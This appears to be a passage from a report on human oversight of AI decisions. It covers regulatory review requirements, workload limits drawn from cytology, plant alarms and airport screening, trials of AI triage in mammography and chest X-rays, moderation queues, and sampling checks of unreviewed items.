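Laws that require a human check mostly describe who should do it and how well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring. The developer must design such a system so that people can monitor it, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. Under the article, those people should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, although awareness alone helped little in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

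Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation therefore has to check which date now applies to its system.

EU data-protection law has a more direct test. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so an organisation may want to show that a person took part. European data-protection regulators say in guidelines from 2018 that token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who never opened the file would clearly fail that test, though European law does not govern Cigna's American claims.

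It is harder to apply to a reviewer who opens every file for 108 seconds. The two AI Act articles and the guidelines set no minimum time per item or maximum caseload. A regulator could treat very short review times as evidence that nobody considered the relevant data, or could argue that the "support" required by Article 26 includes enough time. Both arguments would come after the decisions had taken effect. The Arizona and Florida insurance laws likewise concern how a reviewer reaches a decision rather than how many they make in a day. A few fields do have numerical limits, such as the American limit on how many cervical smears one person may examine in 24 hours.

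## Limits on how much one reviewer may check

A workload budget limits how many items or minutes of review an organisation may ask of one person in a given period. Medical laboratories, chemical plants and airports already have such limits. The American rule on cervical smears is the most detailed, and its daily maximum works only alongside several other requirements.

### One hundred smears a day

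Cytotechnologists look through slides of cervical cells for the few that might be cancerous. Under the federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who spends four hours at the microscope may examine up to 50. Without the minimum time, a screener could rush through 100 slides in a few hours and stay within the limit.

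The limit applies to a screener's combined work at all laboratories. Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), screeners must record how many hours they spend examining slides in each 24-hour period.

Each screener also has a personal limit, which may be lower than 100. A supervisor sets it based on the screener's performance and reconsiders it at least every six months. According to the American Society for Cytotechnology's summary of the rule (ASCT, 2012), the figure of 100 "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

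A qualified colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners have called negative, including some from patients at above-average risk, before the laboratory reports the results. This provides some of the evidence about screeners' performance. The re-examined slides count towards the colleague's own limit, which leaves less capacity for new ones. If the example team re-examined 10% of its approvals, its 600 checks a day would cover about 546 new decisions and 54 repeats.

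The limit of 100 is older than the machines that now scan many slides first and show the screener the areas that look suspicious. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that American regulators set limits of 200 slides a day for one of these machines and 170 for another. Laboratories now count a slide as half a slide if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if the screener also has to examine the whole slide.

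If 30 of every 100 slides need the full examination, the 100 slides count as 80, and a screener can handle 125 a day. If 60 of every 100 need it, the 100 slides count as 110, and the screener can handle only about 90, fewer than without the machine. A team whose AI highlights doubtful passages in a document could count its work the same way.

The 100-slide limit has weaker support than the rules around it. Congress called for a limit in 1988, after newspapers reported missed cancers at high-volume laboratories. The detailed rules, which date from 1992, do not cite an experiment in which accuracy held up to the 100th slide and then fell. In New York, the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) has a stricter maximum of 80 gynecologic slides over at least eight hours, or 6 minutes each. If regulators knew where accuracy starts to fall, their limits would probably not differ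 by a fifth. A laboratory can partly make up for this by lowering the personal limit of someone who misses too much.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Operators in refineries and chemical plants watch a console that sounds an alarm when something needs their attention. The main guides are EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of engineering firms, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives their targets for each console:

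- an average of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running
- no more than ten alarms in any ten-minute period (EEMUA tolerates up to 20)
- less than 1% of the time in "flood", which begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five

The average allows an operator ten minutes to work out what is wrong, correct it and see the plant respond before the next alarm. That is a sensible way to derive a limit, but the ten minutes is a judgement about how long a typical response takes. The EEMUA guide drew heavily on a 1997 report by Bransby and Jenkinson for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. A fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced the edition these figures come from.

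Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested how many alarms people can handle. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) also reports less accurate responses at the higher rate.

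At 20 alarms, working operators were twice as fast as the students. In a test of 25 operators, response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that the research consortium that commissioned the work concluded that a limit of ten alarms is very conservative and that 20 to 25 might be workable. The consortium's members include plant operating companies, which would find a higher limit easier to meet.

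These experiments suggest that the peak limit of ten alarms is safe and perhaps too strict. They provide little evidence about the average limit of one alarm every ten minutes, which applies to normal operation week after week. An operator who can answer 20 alarms in a short test may still learn to ignore them over a year.

Many plants exceed the target average of one alarm per ten minutes. In a survey of 37 consoles, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third met the target and another quarter had one to two alarms per ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 the target would allow.

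When a plant exceeds its alarm limit, operators keep answering alarms while engineers look for ones that repeat needlessly and change or remove them. Unlike the smear limit, which restricts how much one person may check, the alarm limit therefore applies to the equipment that creates the work.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally view X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. This rule applies only when images arrive without interruption. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but did not change this limit.

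*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said the 20-minute limit probably came from vigilance research. It did not come from research on X-ray images, but several groups have since tested it on the job, using images of weapons and other threats that the X-ray system inserts into pictures of real bags.

In a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, screeners' hit rate stayed level for up to 30 minutes when they viewed images at a moderate pace. Above 5.4 images a minute, the rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. A reasonable limit on viewing time may therefore depend on how fast the images arrive.

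Buser and colleagues ran a four-month trial at an airport, in a quiet room away from the passengers. They randomly assigned screeners to view images for up to 60 minutes or for about 20, and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Average hit rates were almost the same, at 85.5% in the long-session group and 85.7% in the short-session group. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the pace was high, as it was for about 15% of images. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

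This is useful evidence against a sharp drop at 20 minutes, but weaker evidence that an hour is safe. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the images from minute 50 came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. With so few people, the comparison between the groups could also have missed a difference of about 4 percentage points.

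A much larger study found a tiny decline even within the legal limit. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. Its estimates imply that the hit rate fell by about 0.6 percentage points between the earlier and later parts of a typical session, and slightly more at a high pace.

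Differences between screeners were far larger. By the same estimates, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92% of the threats, and a screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 80%. Choosing and training screeners well, or giving each one a personal limit as cytology laboratories do, may therefore achieve more than shortening everyone's sessions by ten minutes.

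### Breaks and rotation

Breaks clearly helped people detect brief signals in Mackworth's and Jenkins's laboratory experiments. The evidence that they help people check baggage images is weaker. In a simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had one group of professional screeners take a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening and another work for 60 minutes without a break. Detection did not decline in either group, but those who worked without breaks reported more distress. In a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, novices did equally well over an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted.

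Over longer periods, breaks may matter more for detection. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, they detected fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and responded faster. This suggests they became more reluctant to flag a bag, but the study does not show whether a break would have reversed the change.

Breaks are therefore worth offering for the reviewers' sake, but they may not help reviewers catch more errors. Comfort is also hard to predict from session length alone. In the airport trial, the long-session group reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged, perhaps because they could decide when to stop. They said that viewing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes was ideal.

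These studies provide even less evidence about rotation. Airport screeners already move between viewing images, searching bags and helping passengers, so the airport trial compared longer and shorter turns at the screen and had no group that worked without rotation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that people who oversee AI agents have enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They base this on research on automation and did not test the schedule. They also suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break. One miss is a poor trigger, though, because a reviewer who consistently catches 91% of planted errors will miss about one in 11 even when fully alert.

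Breaks need not reduce review time much if reviewers can do other work during them. On the airport schedule, an eight-hour day has room for 16 viewing periods, or 320 minutes. A member of the example team could check 106 items in that time instead of 120, and would have 160 minutes for email, meetings and rest. But the schedule was designed for people who spend about four seconds on each image. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each document would finish only six or seven before having to stop.

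### Setting a budget for the example team

No published limit fits the example team, so it would have to find its own. It could start by giving reviewers items with known errors and randomly assigning the time allowed for each, so that harder items do not tend to get more time. The table assumes these tests produce the same curve as in the comparison of ways to spend 1,800 minutes.

| Minutes per item | Hit rate | Items per reviewer in 360 minutes | Items per reviewer in 326 minutes |
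|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 240 | 217 |
| 2 | 80% | 180 | 163 |
| 3 | 91% | 120 | 108 |
| 4.5 | 97% | 80 | 72 |

The acceptable hit rate depends on how much harm a missed error does. If the organisation wants at least 85%, 3 minutes per item is the fastest pace in the table that qualifies. At that pace, 360 minutes of review gives a budget of 120 items per person and 600 for the team. If time records show that reviewers have only 326 minutes, as in the radiologists' survey, the team's budget falls to 540. Using the contractual eight hours would give 800, which reviewers could meet only by hurrying or working late.

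The test needs many known errors. About 50 at each pace would usually be enough to tell a 91% hit rate from a 70% one, but telling 91% from 86% would take more than 600. A small team should therefore compare widely spaced paces rather than try to choose between limits of 115 and 120. It should also count false alarms and test some items late in the day, since a pace that works at 10 am may be too fast by 4 pm.

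The result is a maximum of 120 items. At a utilisation of 0.8, the planned load would be 96, leaving room for 24 more on busy days. Items that take twice as long should count double, or reviewers will have an incentive to choose the easy ones. The organisation should repeat the test when the AI changes, because its new errors may be harder to find.

### What happens to item 601

Once the team has a limit of 600 drafts a day, somebody has to decide what happens to the other 400 that arrive. If managers don't decide, a reviewer will have to at the end of the afternoon, and the easiest way to clear the queue is to approve everything left in it.

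The next table compares the options under the earlier assumptions, with no preparation time and only two errors among the 400 drafts that have the lowest risk scores.

| Rule | Decisions taking effect per day | Errors among them | Daily growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: rush through all 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Hold the extra 400 | 600 | 1.1 | 400 |
| Slow the AI to 600 drafts | 600 | 1.1 | 0 |
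| Send 400 to other trained reviewers | 1,000 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Release a random 400 unchecked | 1,000 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Release the safest 400 unchecked | 1,000 | 3.6 | 0 |

European airports may not let cabin bags through unchecked, even when the line is long. A screener or approved software must analyse every X-ray image, and if the screener cannot tell whether a bag is safe, staff must reject it or screen it again. Holding items until a reviewer is free works if quieter hours will follow the peak, but the example team has no quieter hours. After four and a half days, its backlog would contain three days' work, and every new item would miss a three-day deadline. That delay can harm a patient waiting for treatment as much as a wrong answer would.

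Slowing the AI that produces the work can have almost no downside if the work was pointless. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. A review team could apply the same test to each type of item it receives, and stop requesting drafts that nobody needs. When people do need the decisions, slowing the AI only makes them wait at an earlier stage, as limits on submitters do.

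Sending the extra 400 items to other reviewers would add 1,200 minutes of work a day elsewhere, which means at least four more reviewers. Running the whole operation at a utilisation of 0.8 would take six more. Any second team needs its own limit, or the overload moves there. Sharing one queue is cheaper than adding reviewers when some are idle while others are overloaded, but it adds no capacity when everyone is already busy. Latscha and colleagues describe airports that connect their X-ray machines so that any free screener can take the next image.

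**Releasing items unchecked** is the only option that keeps decisions moving without more staff. The harm it does depends on which items go out and whether anyone can undo them. Releasing the safest items is better than rushing reviews only if the risk score predicts risk about as well as the table assumes. The organisation should record these items as unreviewed so that nobody later relies on a check that never took place.

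At a utilisation of 1.67, a limit mostly just moves the backlog, because it adds no reviewers and no hours. If the team releases a random 400 items unchecked, the limit makes matters worse unless each item takes about a minute or more to prepare.

But an unlimited queue also leads to errors that nobody counts. Under a limit of 120 claims a day, the Cigna doctor who denied about 60,000 claims in a month could have decided roughly 2,500. Cigna would then have had to hire more doctors, pay the other claims or openly deny them without a doctor's review. Patients and regulators could have objected to any of those choices. Instead, the signatures on the 60,000 denials made it look as though a doctor had considered each one.

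## Field trials of sorting and reordering cases

If a team leaves some items unread, the harm depends on how well it chooses which ones to skip. Prioritisation means using an estimate of risk to decide which items people review, how soon and how thoroughly. Hospitals have tested it in randomised trials with real patients.

### Ranking items by harm prevented per minute

A team that can't review everything should start with the items that score highest on this measure and work down until time runs out:

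priority = chance of error × harm that catching it would prevent ÷ minutes of review

The harm prevented is small if someone can easily undo the error later. The table applies the rule to four invented types of draft.

| Type of draft | Chance of error | Harm prevented if caught | Minutes of review | Expected harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 2% | $5,000 | 5 | $20 |
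| Complex claim | 20% | $3,000 | 60 | $10 |
| Small refund | 10% | $50 | 1 | $5 |
| Routine renewal | 1% | $400 | 2 | $2 |

Refusals rank ahead of complex claims, even though complex claims are ten times as likely to be wrong. In the hour that one complex claim takes, a reviewer could check 12 refusals and prevent twice as much expected harm. Most AI risk scores estimate only the chance of error, so a team that sorted by score alone would start with the complex claims.

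An organisation can use a ranking to set the order of review, to decide how many people review each item, or to choose which items to leave unreviewed. If the ranking is wrong, an item placed too low waits too long, an item sent to one reader instead of two is still read once, and any error in an unreviewed item remains.

When reviewers will eventually get to everything, the order matters only because waiting can cause harm. But in an overloaded queue, the order also determines which items are never reviewed. If the example team always reviewed the riskiest of its 1,000 daily drafts first, it would never get to the lowest-ranked ones.

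### Sending mammograms to one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the image before switching on marks that showed suspicious areas.

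The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

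| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that at 50 readings an hour, the reduction in readings among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

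The marks and visible scores probably helped radiologists find more cancers, since cutting second readings cannot by itself explain the increase. They may also have made up for some cancers that a second reader would have caught. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital only cut second readings.

The interval-cancer rate was the trial's main outcome because it reflects what screening missed. It was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard for safety, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

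The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers. Chance may explain some of the gap, but many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years, and some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and that the least aggressive non-invasive kind did not increase.

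### How well the risk score sorted the mammograms

Lång and colleagues also counted the cancers found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score another 306 mammograms, none of which led to a cancer diagnosis at screening.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
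| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The riskiest 23% of mammograms contained 98% of the cancers that radiologists found. That is far better than the score assumed for the example team, whose riskiest 60% of drafts contained 90% of the errors. But the software's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Few organisations have nearly that many known errors in drafts or code.

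Sorting cases by risk also makes problems more common in some piles and rarer in others. Lång and colleagues hoped that radiologists who knew a mammogram was high-risk would be less likely to dismiss a faint sign of cancer, as research on the low-prevalence effect suggests. By the same reasoning, a radiologist reading thousands of low-risk mammograms is more likely to miss the rare cancer among them. In 2019, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also warned that removing the easy normal cases could make the remaining work harder and more tiring.

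The radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Lång and colleagues still warn that people may rely too much on the AI once trials have shown it to be safe.

The MASAI rule saves time by removing second readings, so a team that reads each case at most once would gain no time from it.

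### Putting suspicious chest X-rays first

The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), tested only the effect of changing the order in which staff read X-rays. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, AI software alerted staff to X-rays that looked abnormal so they could report on those first. On the other days, staff could still see the AI's findings when they read an X-ray, but the findings did not change the reading order.

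| Median time from the X-ray | AI ordering off | AI ordering on |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed by a statistically reliable amount. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but the result was the same for scans within 14 days, where the median time was eight days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not change reliably either.

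Faster reading made little difference partly because reading was a small part of the wait. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-day improvement in time to diagnosis, so it could easily have missed a gain of half a day.

Patients also had to wait for the next step, a chest CT scan. The median wait in England was 15 days in April 2025. National guidance calls for a scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon, and they were split almost evenly between the two groups. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and then arrange follow-up tests.

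An earlier, much smaller study by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study shortened the wait for both the scan and the report.

The AI marked an opacity, a patch that might be disease, on at least 19,000 of the X-rays, but only 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer. Many of the X-rays at the front of the queue therefore came from people without lung cancer.

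Even the 13-hour gain may partly reflect longer waits in the comparison group. Moving one item forward moves others back, and if every item takes the same time to read, reordering leaves the average wait unchanged. The queue was about two days long, so an X-ray that the AI moved forward on Tuesday could delay one taken on Monday, when the ordering was off.

Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder chest X-rays in this setting. Reordering should help more where the wait for review is the longest one, or where a delay of a few hours matters. A team considering it should first measure how long people wait at each step.

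### Reversing the order of a batch

A team can also reorder items based on the reviewer's attention rather than the items' risk. In English breast screening, two people read each batch of mammograms, normally in the same order. If attention fades, both are least alert for the women at the end. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having the two readers start from opposite ends of the batch, which costs almost nothing.

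The CO-OPS trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Software randomly chose the reading order for each of 37,688 batches, which typically covered about 35 women.

Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked through the cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Three years of routine records from eight centres had suggested a gain of about 0.05 points, or one more cancer per 2,000 women, but the trial nearly rules out a gain that large.

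The readers disagreed about 3.43% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 3.48% when they worked in the same order. If they had been tiring at different points in the batch, they should have disagreed more often when working in opposite orders.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about attention. Only 16 centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second, so some second readings may not have been independent. And a batch of 35 takes only about 40 minutes at the average pace, which may be too short for attention to fade.

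Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, dealt with both problems by looking only at first readers' decisions and following those readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They found no statistically reliable fall in detection. For every five additional women, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008).

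In the English analysis, these small changes add up to an estimated fall of about 4% in the number of cancers found over 100 women, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Records from Norway's screening programme, covering 610,104 women, show a fall of about 5% over the first 100. The two estimates are almost the same, although only the Norwegian analysis found a reliable decline.

### What CO-OPS changes about the laboratory findings

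The English data are hard to reconcile with a steep decline. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON using a laboratory curve for breast images that implies a 15% drop over 100 images, which is outside the interval from the English data.

Other laboratory findings did appear in the field. Readers in England called back 4.7% of women at the start of a session, 3.7% by the 100th woman and 3.2% by the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Readers who went through the batches backwards showed the same pattern, so it did not come from placing riskier women first. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers gradually demand more evidence before calling a woman back and stop searching sooner, while their ability to recognise cancer stays the same. Experiments on long watches also often find that people come to demand more evidence.

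In England, the stricter criterion mostly reduced false alarms, perhaps because the readers started out so willing to call women back that the first suspicions they dropped were very weak. Reviewers who start with a strict criterion have fewer weak suspicions to drop, so the same change could make them miss more real problems. For example, a code reviewer who already approves nearly everything probably won't become more accurate after two hours.

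Mammogram readers, unlike the people in Mackworth's clock test, choose their own pace and breaks, which should help them stay attentive. They must also read at least 5,000 cases a year and have their results audited. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast-screening readers work without interruption for as long as they choose, up to several sessions of 200 women. They think similar results are most likely in other radiology and pathology work where people set their own pace, and warn against assuming them elsewhere.

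CO-OPS is strong evidence that the performance of skilled people who control their pace does not decline much during a reading session, but reviewers facing a deadline or the end of a night shift may do worse. The trial did not test whether rare targets are easier to miss, because cancer was equally rare in both groups. It also did not vary how many mammograms each reader had to read in a day.

### Deciding which posts enter a moderation queue

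On large social platforms, people can review only a tiny fraction of posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which an AI estimates how harmful each post is. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one and sends the rest to a person.

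Fixed thresholds don't account for how much a mistake in a borderline case would matter. Suppose half of one type of post does 0.1 units of harm a day and the other half does 0.1 units of good. The average harm is zero, so the AI sends these posts to reviewers, although a wrong decision would matter little. In another type, one post in ten does 20 units of harm a day and the others do 1 unit of good. The average harm is 1.1, so the AI might remove them all without review. That loses an average of 0.9 units of good per post each day, compared with a loss of 0.05 if the AI either kept or removed every post of the first type.

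Fixed thresholds also don't change with the length of the queue. When posts surge or reviewers are away, too many borderline posts enter the queue, and harmful ones stay online while they wait for review. In quiet periods, reviewers have time to spare while the AI makes mistakes they could have corrected.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm admits a post to the queue only if

w × r × ℓ > number of posts of the same type already waiting

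Here r is the average daily loss from the AI's best decision without review, ℓ is the number of days the post will matter, and w is the weight the platform gives to wrong decisions relative to delay. If w is 5 and posts matter for ten days, the algorithm lets up to 45 high-stakes posts wait but only three low-stakes ones. When reviewers fall behind, the algorithm stops admitting posts until the queue shrinks. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

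The algorithm resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's congested reviewer, who approves more drafts unread as the queue grows, but the platform sets the rule openly and can record which posts it excluded.

Lykouris and Weng prove that their rule performs much better than relying only on AI or only on people when posts stay relevant for a long time. In simulations, it also beat rules that ignore congestion. But they assume that reviewers always reach the right answer, and they did not test the rule on a working platform. If reviewers miss many of the harmful posts they see, sending the right posts to review will help less.

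### When to automate, assist or leave people alone

Even with room in the queue, a person's review may not improve the decision. Agarwal and colleagues studied this in their fact-checking experiment, in which people judged whether statements were true. The AI gave each statement a probability, x, of being true. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were in fact true. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements people judged correctly after seeing the AI's probability. The AI should decide alone when

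V(x) < the larger of x and 1 − x

The right side is the AI's accuracy if it chooses the more likely answer. If the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are correct 90% of the time, asking them lowers accuracy. People should decide when the AI is only 60% sure and they are correct 70% of the time.

In the first stage of the experiment, each participant judged 30 statements, and the researchers used the answers to predict which arrangements would do best. In the second stage, each participant judged 40 more statements under five arrangements. Predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of actual accuracy.

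The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability made no statistically detectable difference. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the probability improved their accuracy significantly, and a simpler three-level signal worked about as well. Assistance helped most in the cases where the AI was confident, so it added little once the AI decided those alone.

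In MASAI, AI assistance probably helped radiologists find more cancers because its marks showed them where to look, which a probability alone cannot do. The fact-checking result is therefore a weak reason to remove assistance that points to specific evidence.

The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues used the participants' results from that experiment to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

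The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might add more. The main analysis also counts every wrong answer equally, whereas under the ranking rule a case with a 2% chance of a wrongly refused operation may deserve review more than one with a 50% chance of a trivial mistake.

### Errors the score cannot see

The main objection to sorting by risk is that reviewers may never see errors that receive a low risk score. The screening trials suggest that such errors are common enough to matter. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the software used in MASAI, in which it gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, which appeared later.

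A score can also be worse at detecting one kind of error than others. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers overall but fewer lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers get lower scores.

In LungIMPACT, the AI classed the X-rays of 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer as normal. People reported an abnormality in 22 of those 55. If nobody had read the X-rays that the AI classed as normal, those 22 patients would have lost that chance of an earlier diagnosis. But people also reported 53 of the cancer patients' X-rays as normal when the AI had marked an abnormality.

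Sorting can still catch more errors than the alternatives when the score has a blind spot. Suppose the example team's AI starts making five new errors a day, all in drafts that the score rates as safe. Fully checking the riskiest 600 drafts still catches about 16 errors, now out of 25, while checking a random 600 would catch about 14. The unseen errors would have to reach ten a day before random selection did equally well. With no preparation time, however, hurrying through every draft would catch more errors than sorting once there were two unseen errors a day.

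More seriously, the team would not notice, because it would still catch 16 errors a day and its records would contain no errors from the 400 unread drafts. Retraining the score on those records would not make it better at detecting the new kind of error. Agarwal and colleagues could check their rule because they knew whether each statement was true, including those the AI decided alone.

Lykouris and Weng address part of this problem by sending some posts to reviewers so the AI can learn from them. If the AI has seen too few posts of a type to know whether to keep or remove them, one such post at a time goes to the front of the queue. This helps with types the AI is unsure about, but not when the AI confidently misjudges a post because it has assigned the post to the wrong type.

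MASAI kept one human reader for every mammogram and used later diagnoses to count the cancers that screening had missed. Both safeguards are expensive, and the follow-up took more than two years. An organisation that leaves its low-risk items unread needs another source of evidence about them, such as complaints, later failures or random checks. Complaints alone are not enough, because someone who benefits from a wrong approval has no reason to report it.

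## Sampled second checks and planted test cases

The example team can learn about the 400 drafts it leaves unread each day by reading a small random sample of them. Someone also has to check the reviewers' work, because the sample is of little use if the person reading it misses errors. Second readers and planted test cases can both help measure how many errors reviewers miss.

### What a clean sample shows

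If a share p of the unread drafts is wrong and the team reads n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Errors among the 400 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.5%) | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 8 (2%) | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 20 (5%) | 64% | 92% | 99% |

Suppose the team reads 100 of the 400 drafts and finds no errors. The highest error rate reasonably consistent with this result is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a p of about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for a clean sample of n drafts is close to 3/n. A 3% rate would mean 12 errors in the 400 drafts, but an exact calculation lowers the limit to 10 because the sample is a quarter of the batch. The risk score predicted two errors, so a clean sample of 100 cannot rule out five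 times that number.

Reading 100 extra drafts takes 300 minutes, a sixth of the team's day. Reading 20 a day takes an hour and covers the same number in a working week. After three weeks with no errors found, the limit falls to 1%, or four errors a day. But pooling the weeks only makes sense if the error rate has stayed the same, and an update to the AI could change it overnight. If the AI began making five new errors a day among the drafts rated safe, a daily sample of 20 would have a 30% chance of including an error on the first day and an 83% chance within a week.

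### When the checker misses errors too

These figures assume that the checker finds every error in the sample. If the checker catches only a share h of the errors, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − hp)^n and the limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(hn). If h is 80%, finding no errors in 100 drafts is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.75%, or 15 errors in 400 drafts.

False alarms distort the result in the other direction. If 0.5% of the drafts are wrong and the checker wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound ones, more than half of the flags will be mistaken. The team can have someone confirm each flag, or correct the total:

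true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(hit rate − false-alarm rate)

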